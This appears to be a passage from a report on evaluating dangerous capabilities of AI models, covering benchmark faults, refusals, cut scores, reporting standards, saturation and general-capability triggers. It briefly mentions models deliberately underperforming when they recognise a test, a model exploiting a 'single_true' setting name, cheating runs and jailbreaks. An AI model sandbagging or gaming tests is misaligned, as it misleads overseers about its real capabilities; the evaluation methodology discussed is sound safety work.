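Mathematics benchmarks have similar problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains that in June 2026 the research organisation corrected 135 of its 350 very hard mathematics problems and removed another 12, which together make up 42% of the original set. According to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, the corrections raised scores across the board but left the rankings broadly similar. This makes sense, since a wrong answer key penalises every model that finds the right answer. Such errors can leave a ranking intact, but they make comparisons with a fixed threshold unreliable.

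| Fault | Effect on the score | How testers can notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require details that the task doesn't mention | lowers it | good solutions fail for the same odd reason |
| The answer key is wrong | lowers it | strong models agree on a different answer |
| Tests check too little | raises it | solutions pass but don't work |
| The model can recall or look up the solution | raises it | the model reproduces the official solution word for word |

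A rule-out test with enough impossible tasks will clear every model. If the grader rejects correct answers on a quarter of the tasks and the threshold is 80%, even a perfect model will score only 75%. Expert review before release can miss such tasks, as it did in SWE-bench Verified, where three engineers had approved each problem, and in FrontierMath, which mathematicians had vetted. Testers should therefore also read the failed attempts on any task that no model solves, and check that somebody can solve it.

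### Refusals

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a scoring program will usually count a refusal as a wrong answer. If a model refuses 40 of 100 virology questions and gets 45 of the other 60 right, it scores 45%, even though it was right on 75% of the questions it tried. The refusals are evidence that a safeguard worked on those questions as the tester worded them. Someone who rewords them, or retrains the model to stop refusing, may get the answers.

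This is why some developers maintain what the Frontier Model Forum calls low-refusal models, which are test-only versions with weaker safety restrictions and sometimes extra training in the dangerous skill. OpenAI gave METR access to both a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol and the final one, presumably for the same reason.

Capability thresholds are used to decide whether a model needs safeguards, which requires testing the model without them, even if the public will never use that version. A test with the safeguards on can show how well they work, which the developer also needs to know. If anyone can download the model's files, users can remove many safeguards themselves, so the unrestricted version is the one that matters.

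Removing the safeguards sometimes lowers a model's score. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) mentions two chemical and biological tests in which an OpenAI model scored higher with its safeguards than without them. Testers should run both versions and use the higher score. The paper also warns that a model may do badly because its developer has removed hazardous knowledge that a determined attacker might be able to recover.

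A model may also recognise a test and deliberately underperform.

### Attempts and budgets

If a model solves a task in 10% of single runs, it will solve it at least once in ten independent runs 65% of the time. With success rate p and n runs, the formula is

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

Ten attempts may not cost much, either. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, they would come to less than $2,000.

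An average over many tasks doesn't show whether more attempts would help. A score of 10% on 50 tasks could mean the model solves every task one time in ten, in which case it would solve about 33 of them at least once if each were run ten times. It could also mean the model always solves the same five tasks and never the others, so extra runs would add nothing. To tell the difference, testers have to run each task several times and record the results for each task separately.

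A model that fails a task 64 times in a row, the number of runs OpenAI gave o3 on each problem, could still have a true success rate as high as about 4.6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker with fifty tries would have a 90% chance of succeeding at least once.

More attempts mainly help an attacker who can tell whether an attempt has worked and can try again if it hasn't. Someone breaking into an undefended network knows whether he has the file, and can start again if he failed to get it. A novice following laboratory instructions may lose weeks on a bad answer without finding out what was wrong with it. Testers sometimes generate several answers and report only the best, which requires an answer key that the novice doesn't have. The best of five answers therefore overstates the help a novice would get.

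Limits on time and computing also lower scores. Epoch AI forces a model to submit its FrontierMath answer once it has used 660,000 tokens (short pieces of text), and ends the attempt at one million. A model that would have solved the problem with two million gets no credit. Such limits are reasonable for comparing models, but an attacker may have more money or patience than the tester.

This problem is easy to spot because many of the failed runs will end at the limit. Testers can raise the limit until the score stops improving. If they run out of money first, they should report the score as only a minimum for the model's ability.

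### What the test report must state

STREAM, the standard by McCaslin and colleagues, is a checklist of 28 items for developers who publish chemical and biological benchmark results. The team consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies, and thinks that extending it to other subjects would be fairly easy. To judge a low score, a reader mainly needs these details from it:

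- the score that would rule the capability out, the reason for choosing it, and whether the testers chose it before running the test
- the exact version of the model, and how its abilities compare with those of the released one
- which safeguards were on, how hard the testers tried to get around them, and how many questions the model refused
- the prompts, tools and harness, and the limits on tokens and time
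- the number of runs, with the average and best scores and a confidence interval
- results under other conditions, such as with better tools
- who wrote the answer key, how they checked it, and any change to the benchmark's recommended format

None of the 28 items covers cheating. A report on hacking or programming tasks should also state how many runs involved cheating and give two scores, one counting those runs as failures and one counting them as successes, as METR did.

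Changing a benchmark's format can hide an improvement between models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example from the Virology Capabilities Test. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor o1, on a version in which each question had a single right answer. In the harder format that the test's makers recommend, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Scores on the easier version had probably reached their ceiling.

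Reed and colleagues used the STREAM checklist to review three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. No report fully described its elicitation or specified a result that would have proved its conclusions wrong. The Gemini report also omitted the human experts' scores. Reed and colleagues added them and found that the model outscored the experts on three of the six tests and possibly matched them on the rest. All three reports predate STREAM, and all three reviewers had helped write it.

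Some details are too hazardous to publish. STREAM lets developers withhold them if an independent body sees them and confirms this in the report. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* goes further and generally reserves in-depth methods for trusted networks. The public then has to rely on the reviewers' judgement of the elicitation, so the report should name them and state whether the developer could have stopped them from publishing. METR disclosed that its report on GPT-5.6 Sol needed OpenAI's approval, and cautioned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

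## Setting the score that counts as reaching a level

Suppose a tester has dealt with the refusals, the faulty tasks and the poor harness, and now trusts the result. The model solved 24 of 40 tagged tasks, or 60%. Somebody still has to choose a cut score to decide whether the model reached the level.

The model scored above the 50% cut score, but it has not clearly passed. The 40 tasks are only a sample of the tasks that could test the same ability, and on a different 40 the model might have solved 20 or 28. A standard 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 45% to 74%, which includes the cut score.

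A model would have to solve at least 27 of the 40 tasks for its whole confidence interval to lie above 50%, and at most 13 for the interval to lie below. Any score from 14 to 26 leaves it unclear which side of 50% the model's true success rate is on. With more tasks, a smaller share of the possible scores is unclear, and 60 successes out of 100 would be just enough to put the interval above 50%.

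The tester should decide beforehand what to do with an unclear result. In a rule-out test, the cautious choice is to clear a model only if the top of its interval is below the cut score. By that rule, a model that solved 18 of the 40 tasks would not be cleared either, even though its score of 45% is below the cut score.

### OpenAI's indicative thresholds

In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI gives each automated test an "indicative threshold", a score fixed in advance as a sign that a model may have reached a capability threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, receives the results. It can recommend treating the capability threshold as reached or not reached, or it can request a "deep dive", which means gathering evidence that takes longer to produce, such as a laboratory study or attempts by experts to get dangerous help from the model. The committee also considers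 how good the tests were, so a score above the indicative threshold is not enough to conclude that the model has reached the capability threshold.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the numbers for four biology tests related to the High threshold, which concerns helping novices create known threats. OpenAI based all four cut scores on how human experts performed. In the last column, every refusal or deliberately incomplete answer counts as a success, so the figures are upper limits on what the model could have scored.

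| Test | Questions | Cut score | Basis of the cut score | Astra | Astra, refusals as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | estimated 80th percentile of 36 virologists | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, on errors in published procedures | 108 | 54% | 80th percentile of 19 scientists with PhDs | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge, on things people learn only by practice | 60 | 80% | the experts' most common answer to each question | 63.3% | 90.0% |
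| TroubleshootingBench, on errors in unpublished procedures | 156 | 36.4% | 80th percentile of 12 scientists with PhDs | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra scored above the cut score on three of the four tests when refusals were counted as successes. As a precaution, OpenAI treated it as High, and noted that further laboratory studies might change that conclusion.

Expert performance is a reasonable basis for a cut score because it ties the number to something people can do. But the High threshold is about novices, so this approach still needs an argument that a model that troubleshoots better than most experts could also guide a beginner. The 80th percentile is also hard to justify over nearby alternatives. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the median expert scored 42% on ProtocolQA. If OpenAI had used the median as the cut score, Astra's adjusted score of 45.4% would have exceeded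 it, and Astra would have passed all four tests.

The ProtocolQA result is not clearly below 54% either. The adjusted score is equivalent to 49 of 108 questions, which gives an interval of about 36% to 55%. The human baseline is also uncertain, because with 12 experts the 80th percentile is roughly the third-best person's score, and one more strong participant could have moved it.

OpenAI described the 54% as the consensus expert baseline in February 2026 and as the 80th percentile in September. A consensus baseline measures how well a group does when its members pool their answers, while the 80th percentile is the score of one good individual. The pass or fail result is the same under either description, but the reason for considering a model below 54% safe is different.

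The result of the tacit knowledge test depended on how refusals were counted. Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly and gave refusals or incomplete answers on another 16. With those 16 excluded, it got 38 of 44 right, or 86%. To reach the cut score of 80% on the full test, it would have needed to answer ten of the 16 correctly. That is quite plausible, so OpenAI's decision to count the test as passed seems right for a rule-out test.

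The same method is useless for measuring progress, because a model that refused every question would score 100%. OpenAI attributes some of Astra's large gains mostly to its safety training, which made it refuse more. A version of the model that doesn't refuse gives a better measurement, and OpenAI used one to test for the Critical threshold.

### Cut scores for things nobody can do yet

A model reaches Critical in biology if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or if it can complete the whole process of making a biological threat on its own. No human group's ordinary performance could supply a cut score for this level. OpenAI instead uses four tests in which a model predicts the results of real but harmless experiments.

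| What the model predicts | Cut score | Basis of the cut score | Astra's best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well altered shells of a harmless virus package their contents | 0.600 | guidance from experts inside and outside OpenAI | 0.528 |
| How mutations change the function of a human protein | 0.60 | internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts | 0.40 |
| Which animals' cells a virus protein can enter | 0.75 | the same | 0.45 |
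| Which mutations appear next in a virus that infects bacteria | 9.40 or lower | the same, and a statistical baseline | 12.58 |

Each test has its own scale. Higher scores are better on the first three, but the last measures error, so lower is better. Astra missed all four cut scores, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical in biology.

OpenAI writes that setting a threshold for each of the three newest tests was difficult, calls its approach preliminary, and expects to change the thresholds as it learns more. For the first test, a simple method based on a freely available protein model scores 0.288, which gives a reference point for the low end of the scale. There is no similar reference point for where danger begins, so it is not obvious how an expert would know whether a model becomes dangerous at 0.5, 0.6 or 0.8.

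It is worth setting the cut score before testing, even if it is partly a guess, because a developer that sees a score of 0.62 first can easily persuade itself that the real danger starts at 0.7. If the developer later has good reasons to revise the cut score, it can publish the old results under both cut scores so that outsiders can see whether the revision changed any conclusion.

One of the tests that OpenAI retired in the same report shows how little a low score can mean. The model had to identify the only one of five candidate proteins that would bind to a target. OpenAI set the cut score at 30% after a survey of 20 experts. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6% and Astra scored 0.0%.

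If a model got credit for naming exactly the right protein, picking one at random each time would score about 20%, so ignorance of biology can't fully explain a score of zero. The model didn't know that only one candidate would bind, so it may have named several each time, or none. Some earlier versions of the model learned this from the name of a setting in the test environment, which contained the words "single_true". The zero was therefore poor evidence that the model lacked the skill, even though it was far below the cut score of 30%.

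### Reading a level off a curve

A single cut score works for a single level. For tasks at several levels of difficulty, Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* suggests a method similar to the ability profiles of Zhou and colleagues. The testers run every task several times, plot the success rate at each level of difficulty, and find the difficulty at which the curve crosses a rate they chose beforehand. Irregular gives 10% as an example.

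Here are invented results for one model:

| Difficulty of the tasks | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 100% | 90% | 60% | 15% | 2% |

With a required success rate of 10%, this model is at level 4. If the testers had required 50%, as Zhou and colleagues did, it would be at level 3, and a reader might assume that it can't carry out level-4 attacks, although it succeeds at about one in seven.

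The rate is fixed in advance, but Irregular gives no calculation behind the 10%. It says only that the rate should mark a reasonable ability to solve the tasks, and leaves the tester to decide what is reasonable. That depends on the attacker, since even 2% is a good rate for someone who can easily make a hundred attempts unnoticed, while someone who gets only one attempt before being detected would want a much higher rate.

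Low rates are also hard to measure. Suppose testers run each of ten level 5 tasks once. A model with a true success rate of 2% has an 18% chance of solving at least one, which would give it a measured rate of at least 10% and place it at level 5. A model with a true rate of 10% has a 35% chance of solving none. Both errors become rarer with more tasks and more runs, which is presumably why Irregular recommends running each evaluation several times.

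Irregular concedes that reducing a success-rate curve to one number loses information. A model whose success rate drops suddenly after level 4 and one whose rate declines slowly can get the same level, but the second is more likely to succeed at level 5. A benchmark can avoid this loss by publishing the curve alongside the level.

### When to average and when to require every step

Most harmful plans need more than one ability. Suppose a plan has five independent steps and the model succeeds at each of them 80% of the time. Its average score on the steps is 80%, but it completes the whole plan only about 33% of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

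Another model might always succeed at four of the steps but never at the fifth. Its average is also 80%, but it never completes the plan alone. If an accomplice can do the fifth step, the plan works every time, and this model becomes much more dangerous than the first, which the average doesn't show.

The cut score for a single step should therefore follow from the success rate that would be worrying for the whole plan. If that rate is 50% and all five steps are equally hard, the cut score for each step should be about 87% (0.87⁵ ≈ 0.5). The cut score should be lower if an attacker can retry failed steps. Repeating each failed step once raises the success rate per step from 80% to 96% and the success rate of the plan from 33% to 82%, so 80% per step is already too high to be reassuring.

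An average is appropriate when the tasks are interchangeable samples of one skill. The 322 virology questions are roughly like this, because no particular question is essential and a model that misses one may well answer the next one correctly. When the tasks are steps that all have to succeed, the tester should look at the weakest step instead of averaging, or better, run the whole plan from beginning to end, as AISI does on its ranges.

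A single success should sometimes be enough to count as reaching a level. If a model finds one unknown flaw in a widely used program, an attacker can use it against thousands of targets, even if the model's 99 earlier searches failed.

In February 2026, OpenAI used several of these rules together to judge GPT-5.3-Codex against its High threshold for cybersecurity. It concluded from past incidents that severe attacks required three skills: finding advanced flaws, automating an attack from beginning to end, and operating consistently enough to do large-scale damage or avoid detection. It set a test for each skill, and a model had to pass all three to count as possibly High.

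The tests used different scoring rules. On the cyber range, a model passed a scenario if it succeeded in at least one of 16 attempts. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of the 15 scenarios, or 80%, compared with eight for GPT-5.2-Codex. A model that succeeds on only 5% of attempts would still pass a scenario more than half the time, so the range measures what an attacker might achieve through repeated attempts. To measure consistency, OpenAI used CVE-Bench, a public set of flaws in real web applications. It scored models by their average success rate on a single attempt, because an intruder who fails often is more likely to get caught.

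GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests. OpenAI had ruled out a High rating for GPT-5.2-Codex because it was not consistent enough. On CVE-Bench, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87%, a difference of about three runs out of 102. If CVE-Bench decided the rating, the cut score was somewhere between those figures, and a second run of the same test might have reversed the order. The cyber range test separates the two models much more convincingly.

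A published proposal for measuring AGI goes furthest in requiring everything. Chojecki (2025), in *The Geometry of Benchmarks*, sorts tests into families such as reasoning, planning and tool use, and rates a system on each family by its worst result there:

F_f(π) = the lowest score of system π on any test set in family f

The system reaches a level only if its score F_f(π) is at or above that level's cut score for every family f. This rule makes sense for a claim of general ability, because a system that fails at planning is not general, however well it reasons. The paper is theoretical and gives no data or actual cut scores.

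Rating a model by its worst result would be a mistake for dangerous capabilities, because a model that was superb at hacking and hopeless at biology would reach no level at all. It would also make faulty tasks distort the rating more. If a model scores 90%, 85% and 40% on three sets of hacking tasks, and the last set has a broken grader, its rating is 40%.

Irregular has a better rule for combining capabilities. An attack can usually be carried out in several ways, each requiring its own set of skills, and a model poses the risk if it has every skill in at least one set. Irregular gives the example of an AI that attacks large company networks without human help. A model that can only write deceptive emails is irrelevant to that threat, but the risk is much greater if it also has a basic ability to exploit security flaws and move from machine to machine.

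A tagged benchmark can follow this rule if its maintainers record which tags belong to the same route. The network attack might have one route that starts with a deceptive email and another that starts with a flaw in the firm's website. To reach the level, a model would need every skill in at least one route. The rule depends on a complete list of routes, and a model could still use one that nobody listed.

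### False alarms and missed thresholds

A cut score can produce two kinds of error. In a false alarm, testers conclude that a model has reached a threshold when it hasn't. In a missed threshold, they conclude that a model hasn't reached one when it has. Lowering the cut score makes false alarms more common and missed thresholds rarer, and raising it does the opposite.

The rule for combining tests has the same effect. Suppose a developer runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, and acts if any is positive. A harmless model would set off at least one alarm 64% of the time. Now suppose the developer acts only if all three of its tests are positive, as OpenAI required for cybersecurity, and each test has an independent 10% chance of missing a dangerous model. At least one test would miss it 27% of the time, and the developer wouldn't act. Requiring more positive tests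 makes a missed threshold more likely, even though it looks more rigorous.

The developer bears much of the harm from a false alarm. OpenAI writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter safety requirements slow the release of models, and gives the withheld GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model that needed more time. Users bear some of the harm too, such as a vaccine researcher whose legitimate questions the model now refuses.

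If a model crosses a threshold undetected, the harm falls mostly on people who had no part in the decision. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. No developer would bear more than a small part of that harm.

A simple calculation shows why this matters for the cut score. Let p be the probability that the model has reached the threshold, given its test results. Acting is worthwhile if the expected cost of a miss is greater than the expected cost of a false alarm:

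p × (cost of a miss) > (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm)

If a miss causes 20 times as much loss as a false alarm, the developer should act once p is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. But suppose the developer would bear only a tenth of the loss from a miss and all of the loss from a false alarm. A miss would then be only twice as bad for the developer as a false alarm, and it would wait until p was above 33%. When p is between 5% and 33%, the developer's interest conflicts with the public's, even if everyone agrees about the evidence. This is a good reason to have somebody other than the developer set the cut score, or at least approve it.

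The numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real costs well. Stelling and colleagues recommend that developers start with the greatest risk they are willing to accept, then use a model of how harm comes about to work out which test results would keep them below it. They also recommend a safety margin, because a dangerous capability can appear unexpectedly. Current practice is far from this. A company that matched the best of the twelve developers on every point would still score only 39% for risk analysis and evaluation, the lowest of the four areas they reviewed.

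OpenAI tends to risk false alarms rather than miss a model that has reached the High level. It says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. It did this with GPT-5.3-Codex. The policy is easier to follow at High than at Critical, because a false alarm at Critical can stop a model's development as well as delay its release.

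Testers can also use two cut scores instead of one. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are not yet among the most capable, begins with cheap preliminary tests and has "pre-hazard" thresholds before the hazardous ones. The preliminary tests should have a low cut score, because a model that scores below it gets no further examination, while a false alarm only adds the cost of a better test.

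### When models pass the rule-out tests

A rule-out test is saturated once nearly every new model scores above the cut score. This can happen quickly. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports that scores on its capture-the-flag challenges rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. A cut score of 60% would have been well above GPT-5's score but too low to rule out GPT-5.1-Codex-Max three months later.

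By February 2026, OpenAI had already stopped reporting the school and college levels of those challenges and kept only the professional level. In biology, OpenAI thinks that two of its four tests for the High threshold, the tacit knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench, may be saturated, and it is considering retiring both. Without them, Astra would score above the cut score on one of two tests instead of three of four.

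Anthropic had similar trouble in February 2026, when it tried to rule out its entry-level research threshold for Claude Opus 4.6.

A model that passes a rule-out test has not necessarily reached the threshold, as OpenAI explicitly says in its governance framework. Testers choose a task that any sufficiently dangerous model ought to be able to do, much as being able to read is necessary for being a lawyer, though most people who can read aren't lawyers. A model that fails the test is probably not dangerous, but many harmless models may also pass it.

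Suppose 10 of 100 models have really reached a threshold. Nine of them pass the rule-out test and one fails by chance. Of the other 90 models, 40 pass and 50 fail.

- Among the 51 models that fail, one has reached the threshold, or 2%.
- Among the 49 that pass, nine have reached it, or about 18%.

A fail cuts the probability that a model has reached the threshold from 10% to 2%, which is very useful. A pass raises it only to 18%, so the model has most likely still not reached the threshold. If the 90 models below the threshold improve until they all pass, but still don't reach it, a pass leaves the probability at about 10% and no longer provides any information.

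GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three of OpenAI's cyber tests, but OpenAI described excellent results on them as necessary but not sufficient for High. The capture-the-flag challenges followed scripted paths, CVE-Bench covered only web applications, and the simulated networks were quieter than real ones and were not hardened targets. When Irregular separately tested the model on CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks with realistic constraints, it solved none of them, so the three passes alone would have overstated its capability.

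Once a rule-out test is saturated, the developer can write a harder one. OpenAI did this for its Critical threshold in biology, replacing two tests with three based on unpublished experiments, whose results models could not have seen in training. OpenAI can use the harder tests to rule out the Critical level for a while, but less evidence supports their cut scores than supports those for the High threshold, which it could at least compare with experts' scores.

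The other way to replace a saturated test is with slower evidence. For the High threshold, OpenAI also uses outside testing, attempts by experts to obtain dangerous help, and laboratory studies of whether a model improves people's work. A laboratory study measures the ability the threshold describes more directly than any quiz, but it takes much longer, and a developer that releases a new model every few months may have to decide before the results arrive. Until then, the developer can treat the threshold as reached, as OpenAI did with Astra, or delay the model, but the saturated test no longer justifies doing neither.

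## Whether a general capability score would do instead

Experts had to write the tests for the High threshold, and some of those tests are already saturated. A developer might prefer to drop dangerous-capability tests and rely on the general benchmark scores it already publishes. If dangerous capabilities rise in step with general ability, the developer could adopt stronger safeguards once a model reached a chosen general score, without anyone having to write hazardous questions.

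Developers would also have less reason to welcome a low score, because a low score on a general benchmark costs them customers.

### Hazardous knowledge and general ability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) suspected that many "safety" benchmarks measured general ability, which would let a company present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety. They measured how closely scores on safety benchmarks correlated with general capability in the chat models of the time.

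They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve general benchmarks, including MMLU, mathematics problems, medical exam questions and tests of common sense. They rescaled each benchmark to have the same average and spread, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of benchmarks on which the models differed most:

capabilities score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here z₁ to z₁₂ are a model's rescaled scores and w₁ to w₁₂ are the weights. This one number captured 70.8% of the variation in the scores. Mixtral 8x22B got 4.85, and the much smaller Qwen-1.5 0.5B got −7.56.

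Next, they compared the order of the models on this score with their order on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 if the two orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. One of the benchmarks was WMDP, the set of questions about hazardous knowledge. Ren and colleagues counted less hazardous knowledge as a better score, which made the correlations negative. With WMDP scored the usual way, they are:

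| WMDP subject | Correlation with general capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.875 | 0.911 |
| Chemistry | 0.811 | 0.830 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.860 | 0.857 |

These correlations are high. For comparison, Ren and colleagues note that scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests, have a correlation of 0.815. The correlations with training compute suggest that a developer could predict a model's hazardous knowledge fairly well before training it.

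But WMDP is a written test of knowledge, and so are several of the twelve general benchmarks. We should expect a model that knows more about medicine to know more about viruses too. The result is much weaker evidence about skills such as breaking into a network.

The 26 models also differed enormously in ability, which makes a high correlation easier to get. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own data: models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark. A developer usually needs to distinguish between models that are close together. The standard formula for a narrower range is

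r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

where r is the correlation among all the models and u is the spread of general scores in the narrower group, as a fraction of the full spread. If r is 0.87 and the group is a third as spread out, the correlation drops to about 0.51. The formula assumes a straight-line relationship and an ordinary correlation instead of a rank correlation, so this is only a rough guide.

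General ability was a poor predictor of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The two had correlations of −0.28 to −0.43 on three sets of jailbreaks, so more capable models were, if anything, somewhat easier to trick. A general score might have shown roughly how much hazardous knowledge a model had, but not how well its safeguards protected that knowledge.

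### Why benchmark scores rise together

Studies of newer models mostly find that scores on different general benchmarks are correlated. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 75% of the variation in scores. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. Pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, had a median of 0.68, not much lower than the 0.79 for pairs from the same category.

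Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. An ECI score could serve as a general trigger for safeguards.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports an apparent exception, a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval, a programming test, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. If that were right, a trigger based on knowledge could miss a model that is excellent at programming. However, the paper accepts pairs of benchmarks with as few as five models in common. With five models, a measured correlation of 0.04 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.87 to 0.89, so this figure may mean very little.

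Even a strong common factor has two possible explanations, which Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, one underlying ability governs performance on many kinds of tasks, so improving it raises performance on all of them. In the contingent case, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work to improve. They rise together only because customers want models that can do everything and developers pay to improve every ability.

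Benchmark scores look much the same in both cases. The post found a general factor that captured about half the variation in scores, and a weaker second factor. Models high on the second factor were good at operating computers and carrying out long tasks, but relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all Claude models. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models had not become exceptional at mathematics as a side effect. The post treats this as only slight evidence for the contingent case, because the second factor was borderline significant.

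A general trigger would be fairly safe if the correlation between general and dangerous capabilities is deep, because nobody could then build a model that was outstanding at virology and mediocre at everything else. If the correlation is contingent, it reflects what today's AI companies choose to build, and a military laboratory or criminal group with different priorities could build a model that doesn't follow it.

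### Policies that started with a general score

Some developers have used general scores more modestly, to decide when to begin serious testing. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes the 2024 policy of Magic, a company developing coding models. If a Magic model scored above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, at the end of a training run, the company would add a full system of dangerous-capability tests and planned safeguards to its policy. It would do this before developing the model much further or releasing it publicly. If the tests weren't ready by then, Magic would stop developing the model until they were.

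Magic named four threats: cyberattacks, automated AI research, autonomous replication and, potentially, biological weapons. A programming score is a sensible early warning for the first three. It has no direct connection with biology, so for biological weapons Magic was relying on the general correlation.

Magic set the trigger only slightly above what models could already score. METR lists a LiveCodeBench score of 48.8% for the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on the version covering April to June 2024. The trigger could still work for Magic, which wanted to know when its own models were catching up with the best, but almost as soon as Magic wrote it, it was useless for telling one leading model from another.

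METR's template for developers behind the frontier has a broader screen. A model counts as safe to develop and release, as far as catastrophic risk is concerned, if it meets three conditions:

- it scores below chosen limits on every general benchmark, such as MMLU and HumanEval
- it scores well below human experts and leading models on every cheap test of a worrying subject, such as laboratory procedures or finding software flaws
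- its developer has not specially trained it on chemical or biological data

If the model fails any of them, the developer has to test directly for dangerous capabilities and adopt safeguards to match. The template leaves the limits blank but says the general ones should be below the performance of the best models of early 2024.

The scores that METR lists for reference show how quickly a model could cross such limits. The middle columns compare OpenAI's GPT-4o, from May 2024, with the company's o1 models, from later that year:

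| Test | GPT-4o | o1 models | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA, multiple-choice version | 57.4% | 73.1% | 79% |
| BioLP-Bench, on laboratory protocols | 20% | 33% | 38.4% |
| MMLU | 85.7% | 91.8% | not given |
| SimpleQA, on short factual questions | 39.0% | 42.6% | not given |

On both laboratory tests, OpenAI's models closed more than 70% of the gap to the experts within a year. A limit of 65% on ProtocolQA would have been well above GPT-4o's score and well below the next generation's. The two general scores rose by only 6.1 and 3.6 points. Percentage points on different tests are not equivalent, and MMLU had little room left to rise. This is still a practical problem for a trigger based on general scores, because a nearly saturated benchmark can rise only slightly while laboratory knowledge improves a lot.

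By 2026, limits based on early 2024 models would have exempted almost no serious new model from full testing. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two models anyone can download, performed about as well in cyber tests as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. So even developers well behind the leaders were far ahead of where the leaders had been two years before.

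A relative trigger goes out of date more slowly. According to METR, version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic has since replaced, called for a new full assessment after either a fourfold increase in effective compute since the last fully assessed model or six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. Effective compute is a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms.

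G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, presumes that its model is below a threshold for a hazardous capability if it does worse on relevant public benchmarks than another company's model that testers have already placed definitely below. This rule is sensible and takes little effort, but G42 chooses benchmarks that are relevant to the capability, so it already has something like tagged tasks.

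### Abilities that advance at different times

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows that models reached expert level at different times in different dangerous subjects. They first matched AISI's expert baseline on open-ended chemistry and biology questions in 2024. In 2025, AISI first tested a model that could complete expert-level cybersecurity tasks, which usually require more than ten years' experience.

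If a company had set its general trigger at the ability of that 2025 model, the trigger would have come about a year late for biology. The difference depends partly on the tests, since only the cyber tasks require the model to do the work itself. But any single trigger will be too late for some capabilities or too early for others, unless they all become dangerous at the same level of general ability.

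The speed of progress also varies. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months. Over a year, the first rate multiplies task length by about 2.8 and the second by about 5.9. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted, though AISI didn't know whether a faster trend had begun.

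This doesn't necessarily mean that hacking has pulled ahead of general ability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* cites a doubling time of 4.2 months for software engineering since late 2024, based on METR's data. That is close to AISI's February estimate for cyber, so a trigger based on programming might have kept up with hacking ability reasonably well.

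Comparing the cyber trend with the Epoch Capabilities Index is harder because AISI measures hours of work, while Epoch AI measures points on a scale it constructed. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 isn't the same amount of intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. If the index gained a steady 15 points a year while the length of cyber tasks grew faster and faster, hacking ability might be growing faster than general capability, or each point might represent a larger gain than the last. It would be more informative to check how much hacking results differ among models with equal scores on the index.

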